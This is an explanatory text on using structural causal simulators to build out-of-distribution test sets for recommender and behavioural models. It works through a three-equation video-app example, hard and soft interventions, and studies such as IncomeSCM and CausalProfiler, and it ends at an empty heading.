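# Simulated out-of-distribution test sets for models of private behavioural data

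## Private behavioural data and the causal terms needed

A simulated out-of-distribution test set is artificial data for testing a predictive model under conditions absent from its training data. A researcher writes a program that generates behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, plays or money transfers, and trains the model on the program's ordinary output. The researcher then changes part of the program and measures the model's error on the new output. Researchers use this method mostly when they cannot access the real records.

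Suppose a university researcher has a model of engagement on a video app, built from viewing histories donated by a few hundred volunteers. The model accurately predicts how many minutes of cooking videos a person watched in a week from the number the app showed them. The company now plans to stop personalising that part of the feed and show people cooking videos at random. The model may then become less accurate. Until now the app has shown cooking videos mainly to people who like them, so a high count has reflected both more interest and more chances to watch. After the change, a high count will no longer indicate interest, and a model that has learned the old pattern will overestimate how much people with high counts watch. Full logs from before and after such a change would show whether the model still works, but the researcher doesn't have them.

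### Why the logs are missing

Access to platform data has shrunk in recent years. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free interface for academic research in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks nearly the same question as the researcher above: when a platform makes a change to protect teenagers, who can independently establish whether it works?

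Privacy law accounts for part of the gap. Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022) write in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* that privacy rules put large real datasets out of reach even for companies' own research and development departments. Payment data is also subject to bank secrecy, a bank's duty not to disclose its customers' affairs. Commercial confidentiality limits what even published research discloses. For example, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, printed a graph from a production training run at the music service Spotify without the numbers on its axes.

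The European Union has tried to open the archives by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" request non-public data from very large platforms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) names what they may ask for. The examples include individual histories of exposure and engagement, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company splits its users at random between two versions of a service. That is almost exactly what the researcher with the cooking model needs. But the right is narrow. As the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain, it covers only services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only research on systemic risks such as illegal content or harm to minors. Someone who merely wants to know whether an engagement model survives a redesign would have to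 show how the answer bears on such a risk. (A platform's commercial interests, on the other hand, are no automatic ground for refusal; they can change the means of access.)

This route has been slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. The European Commission (2026) had counted 49 applications by 19 May. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference keynote in September in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that the regulators had not yet approved any requests for non-public data.

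A few public logs are very good. KuaiRand, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, records what happened when the app inserted randomly chosen videos into people's recommendation lists, which is close to the change in the cooking example. But KuaiRand-Pure, the version that much research uses, keeps only interactions with the pool of videos eligible for random insertion. As *When Category Means Move* (2026) points out, its record of normal recommendations therefore covers only part of the feed. The dataset is also limited to one kind of change, on one app, in the spring of 2022.

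Better access would not solve every problem, because many changes of interest never happened. Balog and Zhai (2024) point out in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that live testing observes people using a running system, so it cannot evaluate a hypothetical one. A platform can change what it shows, but as Stavinova and colleagues note, a live experiment cannot manipulate users' preferences or market conditions.

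Even a complete log of behaviour leaves out some of its causes. It may record that a person watched a video for four minutes, but not whether they were interested, bored or had left the phone on a table. Felekis and colleagues concede that Spotify's data on users and sessions "almost surely" lack some of the relevant confounders, meaning common causes of what the system shows and what the listener does. In a simulator, such a quantity is a *latent variable*, which the program computes but leaves out of the dataset given to the model. The person running the simulator can still look it up, unlike the owner of a real platform.

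### Training and test distributions

A distribution is, loosely, how often each combination of values occurs, such as many videos shown and few minutes watched. Researchers usually test a model by holding back some of the data and measuring its error on them. Since the held-back data come from the same distribution as the training data, this measures how well the model would do on more data of the same kind. An *out-of-distribution test set* comes from a different distribution, and the model's error on it can be far larger.

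In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a review of research connecting causal inference and machine learning, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) stress that a purely statistical model is accurate only while conditions stay the same, and that its predictions may be arbitrarily wrong after an intervention. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but adding storks would not raise the birth rate.

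This happens in recommender systems every day, even without a redesign. Their training logs contain only items that an earlier version showed and users engaged with, but the new model must score a much broader set of candidates. Felekis and colleagues describe this gap as a main reason why tests on logged data often predict performance with live users poorly.

"A different distribution" is still a loose specification, because there are endlessly many and most could never occur on a video app. Identifying the ones that could requires stating what changed and what stayed the same, which in turn requires a model of how the data arise.

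### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each computing the variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term. In the notation of Schölkopf and colleagues,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $X_i$ is the variable, $\mathrm{PA}_i$ is the set of its direct causes (its "parents"), and $U_i$ is the noise, which covers everything else that makes one case differ from another. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so the right-hand side produces the left and the equation cannot be reversed. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and, in the standard case, no loops.

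For the video app, three equations are enough. A person's interest in cooking depends only on noise. The number of cooking videos shown, or exposure, depends on interest and noise. The minutes watched depend on interest, exposure and noise. The graph therefore has arrows from interest to exposure, from interest to minutes and from exposure to minutes. Drawing the noise and computing the variables in that order for a hundred thousand imaginary people produces a dataset with a definite distribution. A program that does this and allows single equations or parameters to be changed is a *structural simulator*.

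The equations make precise the difference between observing a value and setting it. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. Likewise, we learn something about a person's interest in cooking when we observe that they received many cooking videos, because their interest helped to produce that number. We learn nothing about their interest if we set the number ourselves. Observing a value selects cases from the distribution that the equations already produce, while setting it replaces one of the equations, which produces a new distribution.

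Data from normal operation cannot by themselves show which equations are correct. Three explanations fit data on stork counts and birth rates equally well: storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, drives both. Their predictions differ only when somebody changes the number of storks. Anyone who builds a simulator from ordinary logs must therefore take assumptions about what causes what from another source, and every test made with the simulator depends on those assumptions.

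There are two main kinds of change to the equations. A *hard intervention* sets a variable from outside and removes its dependence on its causes. For example, the app might show everyone ten cooking videos a week, regardless of their interest in cooking. A *soft intervention* changes a variable's noise or how it depends on its causes, but doesn't remove that dependence. For example, the app might still show more cooking videos to people who are keen on cooking, but favour them less strongly than before.

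### The procedure in five steps

1. **Write or fit the simulator.** One can write the equations by hand or estimate them from whatever real data are to be had. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, contrast simulators made of explicit rules or interpretable probabilities, whose parameters a researcher can adjust one at a time, with neural networks that imitate logs more closely but are hard to interpret. For testing under interventions the adjustable parts matter a great deal: a simulator that reproduces the logs perfectly is of little use here if nobody can find the equation to change.

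2. **Generate the observational dataset.** The simulator runs unchanged, and the latent variables stay out of the file. *CausalProfiler* (2025), a generator of benchmarks for causal methods, automates this: it draws a causal graph at random and can withhold some of its variables from the dataset.

3. **Train the model** on the observational dataset. This makes a fresh copy of the model. What carries over from the researcher's original is its design and its training method, not the numbers it learned from the volunteers, so the test is strictly a test of a way of modelling.

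4. **Intervene and generate the test data.** The researcher changes one or more equations and runs the simulator again, which yields an *interventional dataset*. In *Use What You Know* (2026) the program removes all arrows into one variable but gives it the same values that it had in the observational run. That variable looks the same as before when taken alone, and only its tie to its causes has gone.

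5. **Compare the errors** on held-back observational data and on the interventional data.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) includes a small experiment that gives a simple example of the later steps. A program generates two related hidden quantities, A and B, and mixes them into the inputs. A linear model then has to recover A from those inputs. The design makes A hard to recover, so the model relies on traces of B. In one version, the model's error was 0.127 on observational data, but 1.89, about fifteen times as large, when the program drew B at random, independently of A. Even at a thousand times its original strength, a training penalty meant to discourage this shortcut reduced the larger error only to 1.76.

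The comparison in step five needs some care because an intervention can make the task itself harder, so that even the best possible model does worse. Simulation helps because whoever chose the noise can calculate how well a robust model could do, and the same experiment includes such a calculation. A model can also be judged on more than one intervention. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports a test of an ordinary regression model on a large number of random soft interventions. Performance worsened first in the model's worst cases, which an average over a few interventions could easily have missed.

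Felekis and colleagues brought the procedure closer to real behaviour with semi-synthetic data, which combines real records with simulated variables. They took real users and videos from KuaiRand, generated clicks with a fixed formula, and gave each video an extra feature that had no effect on clicks. This feature was correlated with user characteristics in the training data but assigned at random in the test data. The two evaluations used the same users, videos and clicks, and differed only in this feature. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above an unclicked one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A standard model fell from 0.725 to 0.691 when the feature was random. A version penalised during training for encoding user information in its video representation stayed at about 0.721 in both evaluations.

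Spotify then tried the same idea in a live test on millions of listeners. The modified ranking model had been no better than the old one on logged data, but in the live test it raised the number of tracks streamed by 0.75% and cut skips by 0.61%. This is encouraging for the simulated test, though the live test did not isolate which shift the gain came from. The researcher with the cooking model, as an outsider, can run only the simulated test.

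How useful that half is depends on three questions. How does the simulator generate its data, and what does it leave out? When one of its equations changes, does the shift produce unfamiliar inputs, or familiar inputs that now go with different outcomes? If a model keeps performing well in the simulator, what can we conclude about the real world, where nobody wrote the equations?

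## How a structural simulator generates observational data

A structural simulator works through its equations in *causal order*, meaning any order that puts each variable after its direct causes. For the video app the order is interest, exposure, minutes watched. Every graph without loops allows at least one such order, and the procedure is short enough that *CausalProfiler* sets it out in a dozen lines of pseudocode:

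1. Draw the noise. For every user, a random number generator supplies one independent value per variable.
2. Compute the variables from causes to effects. By the time the program reaches a variable it has already computed the direct causes, so it only has to put their values and the noise into the equation.
3. Repeat for each user and, if the simulation runs over time, for each time step.
4. Delete the latent variables and save the other columns.

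Time steps allow a simulator to include feedback. Suppose a person's interest in cooking brings them more cooking videos, and the videos raise their interest. A graph with one node for interest and one for exposure then has a loop, so the variables have no causal order. Treating each day's interest and exposure as separate variables removes the loop. Monday's interest affects Monday's exposure, which affects Tuesday's interest, and the program finishes each day before it starts the next.

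The random number generator starts from a number called the seed. Running the program twice with the same seed produces the same noise and therefore the same simulated people. A researcher can keep the seed, change one equation, and see how that affects each person, which no platform can do with real users.

### A simulator with three equations

The smallest useful version of the video app has one equation per variable:

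$$U := N_U, \qquad X := U + N_X, \qquad Y := X + U + N_Y.$$

Here $U$ is interest in cooking, the latent variable; $X$ is exposure; and $Y$ is engagement, the minutes watched. The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Values are measured from the average in arbitrary units, so a negative exposure means fewer cooking videos than usual. One extra unit of exposure adds one unit of engagement, and so does one extra unit of interest at a given exposure.

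Three users might come out like this:

| User | $U$ | $N_X$ | $N_Y$ | $X$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| B | −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 |

The dataset keeps only the columns $X$ and $Y$. Users A and B have the same exposure, A because they like cooking and B by chance, but nothing in the saved file distinguishes the two cases.

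Now suppose that a model has to predict $Y$ from $X$, and that we score it by mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and truth. The best prediction is the average of $Y$ among all users with that value of $X$. Since $N_Y$ averages zero at every exposure,

$$E[Y \mid X] = X + E[U \mid X].$$

Exposure is the sum of $U$ and $N_X$, which are independent and have the same distribution. If we know only the sum, each of them accounts for half of it on average, so $E[U \mid X] = X/2$. The *observational predictor* is therefore $1.5X$. Its error is

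$$Y - 1.5X = \tfrac{1}{2}(U - N_X) + N_Y,$$

which has variance $\tfrac{1}{4}(1+1) + 1 = 1.5$.

The *causal predictor* uses only the effect of exposure on watching. If someone sets the exposure, its value carries no information about interest, which still averages 0, so the prediction is $X$. On the observational data, its error is $U + N_Y$, which has variance 2.

So on held-back data of the ordinary kind, the causal predictor's error is a third larger. Any sensible training procedure will arrive at $1.5X$, because the additional $0.5X$ uses exposure as a clue to interest and the clue is a good one. (A model that also had $U$ as an input could get the error down to 1, the part due to $N_Y$.)

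As with the storks, more data of the same kind would not help. A rival simulator could have no interest variable, with $X$ normal with variance 2 and $Y := 1.5X$ plus noise of variance 1.5. It would generate exactly the same joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, but an extra unit of exposure raises watching by 1.5 units in the rival and by 1 in the original.

The source of a simulator's equations therefore matters a good deal. A researcher can invent them, fit them to records, or combine the two.

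### Simulated users written by hand

A real recommender's log contains slates, which are the lists of items it offered, and the choices people made from them, but not the preferences behind those choices. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests a method for predicting how a new recommender would change what people like. The test required users whose preferences were known, so the paper used simulated users.

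Each simulated user has a preference $u_t$ at time $t$, and the value of an item $x$ to that user is the inner product $x^{\top}u_t$, which is large when the two point in the same direction. The user then picks an item from the slate $s_t$ with probability

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta_c x^{\top}u_t}.$$

The factor $P(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and $\beta_c$ sets how consistently the user chooses the better item. If a slate holds equal amounts of an item worth 1 and an item worth 0, a user with $\beta_c = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with $\beta_c = 4$ picks it 98% of the time.

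The user's preferences also change over time. After each slate, the user updates their expectations about future slates and shifts towards preferences that those expected slates would satisfy better, while giving some weight to their current preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their own tastes. In the terms of the three-equation simulator, preference corresponds to $U$, the slate to $X$ and the choice to $Y$, with an added arrow from the current slate to the next preference.

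The simulation ran 10,000 users for ten steps each under a mixture of recommenders. The prediction model received only what a company would have, the slates and the choices. The simulation also recorded the users' true preferences, so the model's guesses could be checked against them. The model did nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It also predicted how preferences would drift under a recommender that showed random slates, for which it had no training data, and the predicted drift looked much like the true one. The model was given the correct rule for turning preferences into choices, though it still did well with a somewhat wrong one.

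In the same simulator, a recommender trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that optimized only for the next choice. But the long-run recommender had shifted users' preferences toward ones that were easier to satisfy. Measured by users' initial preferences, the items they chose were worth −0.08 under the long-run recommender and 1.99 under the other.

That result is alarming, but the equations almost guarantee it. Carroll and colleagues made $\beta_c$ depend on a user's preferences, so that people with certain tastes choose more predictably and yield more engagement, and they started every user with other tastes. They openly chose a set-up in which manipulation increases engagement. With a hand-written simulator, the researcher knows exactly what every user prefers at every step and how any other recommender would have affected them. But any resemblance between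 these users and real people is assumed, and Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the results would carry over.

### A causal graph imposed on census data

Hand-written equations tend to be too simple, and they are hard to write well for fifteen variables at once. Fitting a flexible model to records gives realistic correlations but does not show which variable causes which. *IncomeSCM* (Johansson, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its data concern income rather than clicks, but the method can be applied to any table with one row per person.

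The simulator fits real data wherever they are available and builds complexity by chaining simple, hand-designed steps. The real data are the Adult dataset, an extract from a 1994 US census database with 30,162 complete records of age, education, occupation, income and other variables. Each person appears only once, so the records show how the variables are related in a single year but not how they change over time.

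Johansson first drew the arrows of the causal graph by hand. Age, sex, race and native country have no causes in the graph, education comes early, and income comes last. Some of these arrows are debatable. For example, an earlier and otherwise very similar graph of the same dataset reverses the arrow between marital status and education.

With the arrows fixed, he fitted one equation per variable for the first year. For a number such as weekly working hours, the equation is a regression on the direct causes plus random noise scaled to the regression's errors. For a category such as occupation, it is a classifier that outputs probabilities, and the program draws a category from them. Some of these equations explain very little of the variance. The one for working hours explains 28%, so most of the variation in hours between simulated people comes from the random noise.

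Johansson had no data to fit for later years, so he wrote the rules himself. Age goes up by one each year. A person's family relationship (husband, wife, unmarried and so on) stays the same with a fixed probability, and otherwise the program draws a new one from the first-year equation. He justifies these simple rules by arguing that most things are easy to predict from a recent value, just as tomorrow's weather is usually close to today's.

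He also had to create two of the most important variables. The census extract doesn't record whether someone is currently studying, so he added a variable for this and chose by hand the coefficients that determine who studies. The extract gives income only as above or below \$50,000, so he trained a model to predict which group a person is in, then rescaled its output into dollars so that the average matched US pay.

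The simulated population mostly resembles the real one. Women make up 32.4% of both, and the shares of most occupations and races are close. But 13.5% of the simulated people are wives, compared with 4.7% in the census extract, and 42% earn more than \$50,000, compared with 25%. Johansson attributed the income gap to calibrating to recent pay levels.

The benchmark built on this simulator tests how well different methods estimate the effect of a year of full-time study on income several years later. To get the true effect, Johansson simulated the same people twice from one seed, once with all of them studying full-time in year two and once with none of them studying. The average gain was \$40,919. He then applied a range of estimation methods to 50,000 observational records and compared their estimates with the true effect.

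The methods predicted income much better than they estimated the effect of studying. For example, one random-forest method fits a single model with studying as one more input, and another fits separate models for people who studied and people who didn't. Both accounted for 84% of the variance in held-back incomes. The single model captured only 3% of the person-to-person variation in the effect of studying, while the pair of models captured 30%, the best result of any method with the full set of variables. The single model was more accurate on the average effect, with an error of \$487 compared with \$2,719 for the pair.

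Methods that reweight people by their probability of studying did even worse, and one missed the average effect by \$57,025, which is more than the effect itself. Their models predicted who studies almost perfectly, and this probably contributed to the errors. If the other variables nearly determine whether a person studies, there are few comparable people to contrast between those who study and those who don't.

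These failures come from a different source than the error of $1.5X$. This benchmark has no hidden common causes, and the dataset includes every direct cause of studying, so a method with unlimited data and a flexible enough model would estimate the effect correctly. Good accuracy on observational data can therefore hide a wrong answer about an intervention even when nothing is missing from the records. Deleting the column for previous income, which affects both studying and later income, would add the difficulty of the cooking example.

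Johansson knows exactly what effect studying has in the simulator. The simulator's first-year correlations come from data on real people, to the extent that the fitted equations capture them. The directions of the causal arrows, the yearly changes and the studying variable itself are assumptions, and the effect in dollars depends on all of them.

The figure of \$40,919 came out of several years of chained equations; nobody chose it. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (Yang, Tarp and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user specify the result of the intervention directly. Its simulator has three parts, which can all be neural networks. The first generates the background variables together with the treatment. The second, $f(x, \eta)$, gives the outcome when someone sets the treatment to $x$, with $\eta$ as standard normal noise. The third links $\eta$ to the background variables, so that some kinds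 of people get systematically high outcomes in the observational data.

The cooking example fits this form with $f(x, \eta) = x + \sqrt{2}\,\eta$, so setting exposure to $x$ produces engagement with mean $x$ and variance 2. Substituting $\eta = (U + \xi)/\sqrt{2}$, where $\xi$ is fresh standard normal noise, gives the original equation, $Y = X + U + \xi$. If $\eta$ is pure noise instead, interest affects watching only through exposure and the observational predictor becomes $X$, but the effect of setting exposure is still what the user specified. A researcher can therefore adjust the confounding without changing the effect, which is awkward to do when the effect results from a long chain of equations.

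Yang and colleagues can also fit all three parts to real data. The effect is then an estimate that is correct only under their assumptions, mainly that the records contain every common cause of treatment and outcome and that every combination of treatment and background can occur. Logs from the cooking app would violate the first assumption. If the method were fitted to exposure and minutes alone, it would return an effect of 1.5.

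### Real listening sessions, invented interventions

A simulator can also be semi-synthetic, like the KuaiRand test in the previous section. *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions* (Yu, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2024) uses real listening sessions from Spotify to test predictions about sequences of interventions, such as promoting one type of music to a listener this week and another next week. The model is meant to predict how a listener will respond to an intervention they have not yet received.

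The simulator is built from a public log of listening sessions that records which tracks a person heard and whether they skipped them. In a sample of 6,000 sessions and 26,707 tracks, each session is described by a short list of numbers, and the tracks are sorted into ten clusters of similar size. Two equations are then fitted to these data. A neural network predicts the cluster of the next track from the session so far, and a linear regression estimates how a running count based on the skip records depends on the cluster. To generate a new sequence, the program takes a real session's description and starting values, draws the next cluster, computes the count, and repeats the last two steps.

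The log contained no interventions, so Yu and colleagues simulated them. Each of the four types changes how often tracks from the various clusters come up. An intervention's effect is a multiplier that decays from one level towards another, and the program draws both levels and the speed of decay at random from fixed ranges. In the middle of the range for two of the types, the multiplier starts at 3.0, drops to about 2.7 after one step and settles at 1.75. The timing is also random, but every listener starts with 25 steps without interventions, receives at most three types, and has at least two steps without interventions after each. Yu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with five seeds, which gave five versions of how listeners might respond.

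Yu and colleagues' own model has this multiplying structure built in. One step after a new intervention, its mean squared error was 68, against 130 for the best general-purpose sequence model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent neural network), and 133 for a transformer. When they replaced parts of the structure with general neural networks, the error rose to 254 in one version and 758 in another. They conclude that flexibility alone cannot make up for missing structure, and that more training data does not close the gap.

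It would be careless to read this as a finding about Spotify listeners, because the invented effects follow the same decay formula that the winning structured model assumes. The match isn't perfect, since the simulator's multipliers act on the choice of track and affect the skip count only indirectly, but it surely helps. The model's advantage also shrinks with time. Five steps after the intervention, the errors were 80 for the structured model and 86 for the LSTM.

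Yu and colleagues know the exact effect of every intervention in this simulator because they drew it. They learned from real people which tracks tend to follow which, and how skipping varies with the type of track. Both are correlations from normal use, and Yu and colleagues assume that they can be treated as equations that stay the same when someone changes what listeners hear. They also assume the shape of the response. The experiment supports the claim that, if interventions combine by multiplication and fade in roughly this way, a model with that structure needs far less data to predict the effect of a new one.

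### Sampling many simulators

A single simulator can favour one method by accident. *CausalProfiler* reduces this risk by generating simulators at random, within limits the user sets on the number of variables, the number of arrows, the form of the equations and the share of variables to hide.

To draw a graph, the program puts the variables in a fixed order. It then gives each one a random number of direct causes, chosen from the variables before it, so the graph can't contain a loop. It fills in the equations, which can be linear functions, small neural networks with random weights, or tables that list an output for every combination of causes, and then runs the sampling procedure described above. The current version saves only observational data, but it also computes the true answers to questions about interventions, so a researcher can score a method's estimates against them.

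*CausalProfiler* compares four neural methods for estimating average effects on 500 random simulators per setting. When the simulators used linear equations, a method based on diffusion models had the lowest mean error, 0.153, although its largest single error was 34. A graph autoencoder crashed or returned invalid numbers in 53% of these linear cases. When the equations were small neural networks, the autoencoder had the lowest mean error, 0.009, and the diffusion method had the highest, 0.028. Someone who tested only on one hand-made linear simulator could therefore have chosen the diffusion method without learning that it performed worst with neural-network equations.

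The generator is mathematically guaranteed to give every dataset within the user's limits a probability above zero, provided its equations are sufficiently detailed tables. The guarantee is limited because it requires the program to include every possible table for each variable. A yes/no variable with three yes/no causes has 256 possible tables, but if all four variables have four possible values, the number is $4^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. A probability above zero can also be tiny. The paper states that its datasets are "not uniformly distributed" and that some kinds hardly ever turn up unless the user asks for them.

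For tests of robustness, the most important gap is that randomly generated simulators often have no hidden common causes. *CausalProfiler* reports a check of 9,600 random simulators with three to five variables each. Even where the program hid 30% of the variables, 83.3% of the simulators had no hidden common cause. A hidden variable is a common cause only if it influences at least two of the remaining variables, and most variables in a small, sparse graph don't. A method that worked perfectly without hidden common causes and failed completely with them would therefore succeed on five out of six of these simulators, and its average score would look respectable.

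The check also showed that causes and effects in the random tables were negatively correlated far more often than positively. This pattern was unplanned, and the paper does not establish why it occurs. Each sampled simulator still has an exact answer, so the error measured on any one simulator is valid. But the average error over many simulators also depends on how often the generator produces each kind, which the user can only partly control. For hidden common causes, the paper recommends larger and denser graphs, with at least ten variables and an arrow between half of the possible pairs. A researcher can also measure each simulator's properties after drawing it and keep only the simulators with the structure the test needs.

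## Hard and soft interventions as test sets

In a structural causal model without loops, the joint distribution of all the variables is a product with one factor per equation:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p_i(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of $x_i$. For the cooking app the product is $p(u)\,p(x\mid u)\,p(y\mid x,u)$. The three factors describe how interested people are, how many videos the app shows to someone with a given interest, and how long people watch given both.

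An intervention on $x_j$ replaces the factor $p_j$ with a new one, $\tilde p_j$, and keeps the others. A hard intervention uses $\tilde p_j(x_j)$, which ignores the direct causes of $x_j$. A soft intervention uses $\tilde p_j(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$, which still depends on the direct causes but differs from the old factor. Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020) write interventions in this form in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*. They also point out that this form works only for the causal factorisation. With any other factorisation, we generally have to change several factors to describe one intervention.

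This matters because the model's data include $x$ and $y$ but not $u$. The natural factorisation of those two columns is $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and a change to the exposure equation alone can alter $p(y\mid x)$. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies a class of models with the same structure as the cooking example. In these models, an intervention on $X$ never changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ and the hidden variable, but it may change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ alone.

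### Shifting a variable and setting it

Soft interventions come in three common forms, which Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026) use side by side in *SCOUT*, a method for recovering causal graphs. One adds a constant to a variable's noise, another rescales the noise, and the last changes the function itself, for example a coefficient. For exposure, these are

$$X := U+N_X+s,\qquad X := U+kN_X,\qquad X := aU+N_X.$$

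With $s=1$, the app shows everyone one more unit of cooking videos. With $k=2$, the feed is more random. With $a=2$, the app favours keen cooks twice as strongly as before.

In a linear simulator, an additive shift and a hard intervention need different matrices. Stack the variables into a vector $V=(U,X,Y)$ and the noise terms into $N$, and let $F$ hold the coefficients. Then $V=FV+N$, so

$$V=(I-F)^{-1}N,\qquad (I-F)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\2&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

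Each column of this *propagation matrix* shows how much one extra unit of a noise term adds to every variable. In the first column, an extra unit of interest adds one unit of exposure and two of watching, one directly and one through the extra exposure.

An additive shift $\xi$ enters the equations in the same way as noise, so it changes $V$ by $(I-F)^{-1}\xi$. The original matrix is still correct because every arrow is still there. A hard intervention on $X$ removes the arrows into $X$, so we first have to set the row for $X$ in $F$ to zero and recompute $(I-F)^{-1}$. If we kept the old matrix and only replaced $N_X$ with the chosen value $x$, exposure would be $U+x$ instead of $x$.

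Hard and soft interventions also differ when we change two variables at once. Adding 1 to both interest and exposure raises exposure by 2 and watching by 3. Setting both to 1 makes exposure 1 and watching average 2, because interest no longer affects exposure.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) rely on the distinction between hard and soft interventions in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*. They calculate the smallest change that would get a rejected loan applicant approved when changing one feature, such as income, also affects others, such as the debt ratio. They treat the applicant's action as an additive shift, count only the direct change as effort, and use the original matrix to calculate the resulting changes. They warn that their formula does not hold for simultaneous hard interventions.

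Rerunning the simulator with the same seed shows how each change affects the three users from before. Each cell lists exposure first, then watching.

| User | Unchanged | Shift, $s=1$ | Exposure set to 1 | Coefficient, $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 2.3 | 1.8, 3.3 | 1, 2.5 | 2.0, 3.5 |
| B | 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 1.1 | 1, 0.3 | 0.3, −0.4 |
| C | −1.6, −2.1 | −0.6, −1.1 | 1, 0.5 | −2.6, −3.1 |

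After the shift, users A and B still have the same exposure. Doubling the coefficient gives them different exposures, because A likes cooking and B doesn't. Setting exposure to 1 gives all three users the same exposure.

### How the two predictors fare

On the observational data, the observational predictor $1.5X$ has an error of 1.5 and the causal predictor $X$ has an error of 2.

Now draw exposure at random, independently of interest, but keep its old variance of 2. This is a hard intervention, and a histogram of exposure looks exactly as it did before. The observational predictor's error is now

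$$Y-1.5X = U+N_Y-\tfrac12 X,$$

which has variance $1+1+\tfrac14\cdot 2=2.5$. The causal predictor's error is $U+N_Y$, as before, with variance 2. The observational predictor has gone from the better model to the worse one, although nothing about its inputs has changed when we look at them alone.

Next, change the coefficient of interest to $a$. The observational predictor's error becomes

$$Y-1.5X=(1-\tfrac12a)\,U-\tfrac12N_X+N_Y,$$

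with variance $(1-0.5a)^2+1.25$. That is 1.25 at $a=2$ and 3.5 at $a=-1$, where the app shows fewer cooking videos to people who like them. The causal predictor stays at 2, so the observational predictor is better for any $a$ between about 0.27 and 3.73.

The same algebra covers the other interventions on exposure:

| Intervention on exposure | Error of $1.5X$ | Error of $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 |
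| Additive shift $s$ | $1.5+0.25s^2$ | 2 |
| Noise multiplied by $k$ | $1.25+0.25k^2$ | 2 |
| Coefficient $a$ | $1.25+(1-0.5a)^2$ | 2 |
| Set to a constant $c$ | $2+0.25c^2$ | 2 |
| Random draw, mean 0, variance $v$ | $2+0.25v$ | 2 |

Which model performs better therefore depends on the choice of intervention. Someone who tested only at $a=2$ would report that the observational predictor is robust, and even more accurate out of distribution than in training, but would report the opposite if they tested only with the random draw. Each report would be correct for the test set used.

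A hard intervention can also fail to separate the models. If the app gives everyone the average exposure, $c=0$, both models predict 0 for everybody and both have an error of 2. The intervention removes the relation between interest and exposure, but a test at that single value can't show that one of the models relied on it.

Changing the coefficient $a$ changes both how strongly exposure depends on $U$ and the variance of exposure, which is $a^2+1$. We can keep the variance at 2 by rescaling the noise: $X:=aU+\sqrt{2-a^2}\,N_X$. The observational predictor's error is then $2.5-a$. Training is the case $a=1$ and the random draw is the case $a=0$, so the hard intervention is one member of a family of soft ones. The two models have equal error at $a=0.5$.

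The causal predictor is not always the best model, even on hard tests. At $a=-1$ the best predictor is $0.5X$, with an error of 1.5, compared with 2 for the causal predictor. The advantage of the causal predictor is that its error stays the same when the exposure equation changes. Its error can still rise when the equation for watching changes. If each unit of exposure added two units of watching instead of one, the causal predictor's error would be 6 and the observational predictor's would be 3.5.

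One way to choose between models is by their worst error over a whole set of interventions. Christiansen and colleagues stress that the causal model need not win this contest either if the interventions are bounded. For example, suppose that the app may shift everyone's exposure by any amount between $-S$ and $S$. Among predictors of the form $bX$, the smallest worst-case error then belongs to

$$b=1+\frac{1}{2+S^2}.$$

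With $S=2$, this predictor is about $1.17X$. Its worst error is 1.83, compared with 2 for the causal predictor and 2.5 for the observational one. The best slope approaches 1 only as the permitted shifts grow without limit.

Adding one random hard intervention to the set changes the answer. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) proves, for a general class of models, that the causal function has the smallest possible worst-case error if the set contains at least one intervention that removes the hidden confounding. In the cooking example, no predictor can have an error below 2 under the random draw, and the causal predictor has an error of exactly 2 under every intervention on exposure. A benchmark that includes a randomised condition and ranks models by their worst score therefore favours causal models by construction. The researcher may want this, but should state it as a decision about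 which changes to guard against.

### Definitions and borderline cases

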